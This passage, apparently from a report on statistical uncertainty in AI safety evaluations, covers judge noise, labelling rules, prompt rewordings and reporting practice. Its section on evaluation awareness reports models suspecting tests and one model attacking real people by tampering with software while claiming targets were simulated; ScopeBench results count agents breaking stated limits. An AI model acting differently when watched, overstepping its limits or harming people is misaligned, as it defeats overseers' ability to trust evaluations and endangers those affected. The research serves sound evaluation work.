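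This problem can be smaller for judged scores, because nearly all their uncertainty comes from the human-labelled outputs. Suppose the 10,000 responses in the running example are ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, again with a correlation of 0.3 between labels for the same prompt. If the evaluator picks the 500 human-labelled responses at random, few of them share a prompt. The correlation between influence values is only 0.02, and the standard error rises from 0.85 to 0.92 points. If people instead label all ten responses to each of 50 prompts, and the prediction errors are as strongly correlated as the labels, the standard error is 1.6 points. An evaluator should therefore spread the human labels over as many prompts as possible.

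The grouped formula works for any score with an influence curve, including scores that are not simple averages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) studies such scores under clustered data, including the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. The formula needs a reasonable number of groups. If all the prompts come from five families of attack and the evaluator wants to generalise to new families, the standard error is calculated from only five sums. It is more honest to report a result for those five families alone.

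### The choice of judge and its instructions

A different judge, or the same judge with different instructions, would have given a different score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much these choices matter for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored 141 responses from four models, using five versions of the judging instructions and eight repeats of each. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average safety score among its sources.

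| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which judge scores the responses | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a negligible effect. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included all the measured sources of uncertainty. Including those sources would make the intervals about two to three times as wide.

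These shares are rough because they rest on only three judges. If the three were a random sample of possible judges, the true spread among judges could be from half to six times the observed spread. The balance of sources also differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt less than 3%. Messing left out one wording that did not ask for a letter answer and so caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

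More data do not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and instructions. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, a 95% interval from one judge and one set of instructions had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. The "true" value was the average over all 15 combinations of three judges and five sets of instructions, so the test measured agreement with a panel of models. Messing distinguishes this consistency from correctness, which requires outside evidence. Averaging the panel's 1-to-5 ratings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. Averaging direct comparisons instead raised it by only 1.3 points.

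Averaging across judges cannot remove an error they all share. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points and context by 69 to 85 points. It argues that effects this large and systematic cannot be treated as random noise.

Correcting the score with human labels on a random sample solves most of this problem, because the choice of judge then affects only the width of the interval. Messing's extra variance therefore applies mainly to uncorrected scores and to scores corrected with borrowed labels. Correcting with several judges and reporting the most favourable estimate reintroduces bias, so evaluators should choose the judge before they see the estimates.

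Developers can exploit uncorrected judge noise in the same way. Messing calculates how much a developer would gain by entering 27 equally good variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, the expected gain is 10 rating points if people vote, 41 if a single judge with one set of instructions replaces them, and 7 if the leaderboard averages the 15 combinations.

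### Human labels and actual harm

This report has so far treated the human label Y as the truth. In practice, Y depends on the labelling protocol, which sets who the raters are, what instructions they follow, which categories they can choose and how they settle disagreements. The theory guarantees coverage of the average Y under that protocol, however well or badly Y measures harm.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* how much the categories can matter. Two of the researchers independently labelled 240 responses to jailbreak attempts as safe, ambiguous or harmful. They agreed on 193 and settled the rest by discussion, which left 74 safe, 108 ambiguous and 58 harmful. A yes-or-no score needs a rule for counting the 108 ambiguous responses.

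| Rule for ambiguous responses | Harmful rate | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 24% | 19% to 30% |
| Leave them out | 44% | 36% to 52% |
| Count them as harmful | 69% | 63% to 75% |

No two of the three intervals overlap, although all describe the same labels. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so ambiguous cases are probably less common in ordinary test sets. Even on the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label only 103 times, and the HarmBench classifier 88 times.

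Raters can also make plain mistakes, which bias a score just as a judge's mistakes do. If raters miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly call 2% of harmless ones harmful, a true rate of 5% will be measured as 6.4% on average, however many responses they label. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that a judge can agree more closely with human labels without getting closer to the truth.

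Some disagreement among raters reflects real differences of opinion. An evaluator can account for these by defining the estimand as an average over both raters and responses, but then the raters are a sample too. Suppose the share of responses that each rater would call harmful varies across raters with a standard deviation of 2 points. If five raters divide the 500 labels, this variation contributes a standard error of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, and raises the total from 0.85 to about 1.2 points. Collecting more labels from the same five people would not reduce the 0.9.

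### What can an evaluator learn without trusted labels?

With one judge and no trusted labels, the evaluator knows only how often the judge flags outputs. A flagged share of 14% is compatible with almost any harmful rate, because nothing limits the judge's errors. A second judge gives three independent shares (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags), but there are five unknowns: the harmful rate and two error rates for each judge.

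A third judge makes the numbers match. The eight possible combinations of verdicts give seven independent shares, and there are seven unknowns. If the judges' errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed, any two judges a and b agree beyond chance only because both respond to the truth:

Cov(S_a, S_b) = θ(1 − θ) × J_a × J_b

where J is again sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The evaluator can then solve for θ without any human labels, provided that each judge does better than guessing.

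This method fails when judges share mistakes, and the data may not show it. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and another 5% are harmless but look harmful to every judge, such as refusals that go on to discuss the dangerous subject. If the judges treat both groups the same way, the equations have an exact solution with a harmful rate of 10%. More responses would make that wrong estimate more precise. Human raters who share mistakes would cause the same error, so agreement among raters shows only that they are responding to the same thing, which may or may not be harm.

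### Other wordings of the same request

A fixed prompt set may also differ from the requests a model receives in use. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested one such difference, wording, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from two standard test sets and presented each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all five forms to five models, which are now old, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

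No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were significant after correction for multiple tests, and only one of those was an increase in unsafe responses. But different requests failed in different forms. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, drew a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For two of the models, repeating the original wording five times at temperature zero never changed a verdict, so such reruns would not reveal these failures.

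The title says that single prompts underestimate sensitivity, but whether they underestimate the unsafe rate depends on the estimand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 14.9% of requests in the original wording. The average over the five forms was 10.2%, but 27.8% of requests drew an unsafe response in at least one form. The ordinary interval around 14.9% runs from 11.3% to 18.5% and contains neither of the other two rates. The average is more relevant to users who each phrase a request once, and the 27.8% to an attacker who keeps trying. Neither rate estimates how often the model would respond unsafely in deployment, because the five forms are not a sample of the ways people write, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same machine-translation tools.

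### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently on a test that matches deployment word for word if it suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for the same model, a judge working from the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In a LessWrong post that discusses this figure, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic's system card offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

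It is hard to guess whether a model that suspects it is being tested will act more or less cautiously. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits during security work, notes that such a model might be more cautious than usual, or might treat the task as a game and cross lines it would respect with a real client.

The evaluator faces another missing-data problem, because how a model acts when it does not suspect a test can be observed only in runs where it has no suspicion. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs remain. If none of those 40 shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%, assuming the runs are a random sample. They probably are not, because some situations look more like tests than others. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of task that always arouses suspicion,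 because positivity fails when there are no suspicion-free runs to reweight.

Bad behaviour is still informative when a model suspects it is in a simulation. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

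### Current reporting practice

Many published scores omit the simplest of these uncertainties. Messing finds that the original SWE-bench and Tau-bench results have no intervals, and that MLE-bench and PaperBench give standard errors that count only repeated runs of the same tasks. OpenAI used a similar method in its GPT-5 system card and warned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlapped for all 16.

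NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide and asked for comments by March 31, 2026. It says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

Developers sometimes express wider uncertainty in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. An interval around a test score would not include this kind of uncertainty. AISI checked an automated cheating monitor against examples that people had found, and describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. The counts are lower bounds only if the monitor raises few false alarms, which AISI worked to reduce.

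*ScopeBench* gives an unusually full account of judge error. Caldwell and colleagues gave each of eight models 30 tasks that it could complete only by breaking a stated limit, so a model that submitted the secret code at the end of a task had certainly broken the limit. For runs without the code, a judge checked the record for other violations. The main results are a lower bound, which counts only the proven violations, and a total that adds the violations the judge found.

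To estimate the judge's errors, an expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the passed runs. After reweighting, the judge's estimated sensitivity was 100% and its estimated specificity was 90.5%. Caldwell and colleagues then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the runs without a code and presented the result as a sensitivity analysis. The next table lists their figures for three models. Its last column instead uses the audit to assume that 72% of the judge's flags (36 of 50) are correct for every model.

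| Model | Proven violations | Judge's verdicts taken as correct | Same specificity for every model | Same precision for every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 56.2% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 10.8% |

For Trinity, the published correction treats all 16 of the judge's additional flags as false alarms. Assuming equal precision instead more than doubles the violation rate. One audit pooled across eight models is not enough to determine which assumption is better, but the published intervals for the corrected rates are wide enough to include both results. They are wide partly because whole tasks were resampled. For Opus 4.8, the interval around the uncorrected rate is about ±12 points, but it would be ±7 if the 180 runs were treated as independent.

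The estimate of perfect sensitivity is also uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 passed runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.8% among all passed runs, which would put the judge's sensitivity at about 82%. Specificity varied even more between samples. In an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, it was only 65.4%, and most of the judge's false alarms were on runs the labellers disagreed about. If Caldwell and colleagues had used that figure, the expected false alarms alone would have exceeded the judge's flags for six of the eight models, and the correction would have estimated no violations beyond the proven ones for those six.
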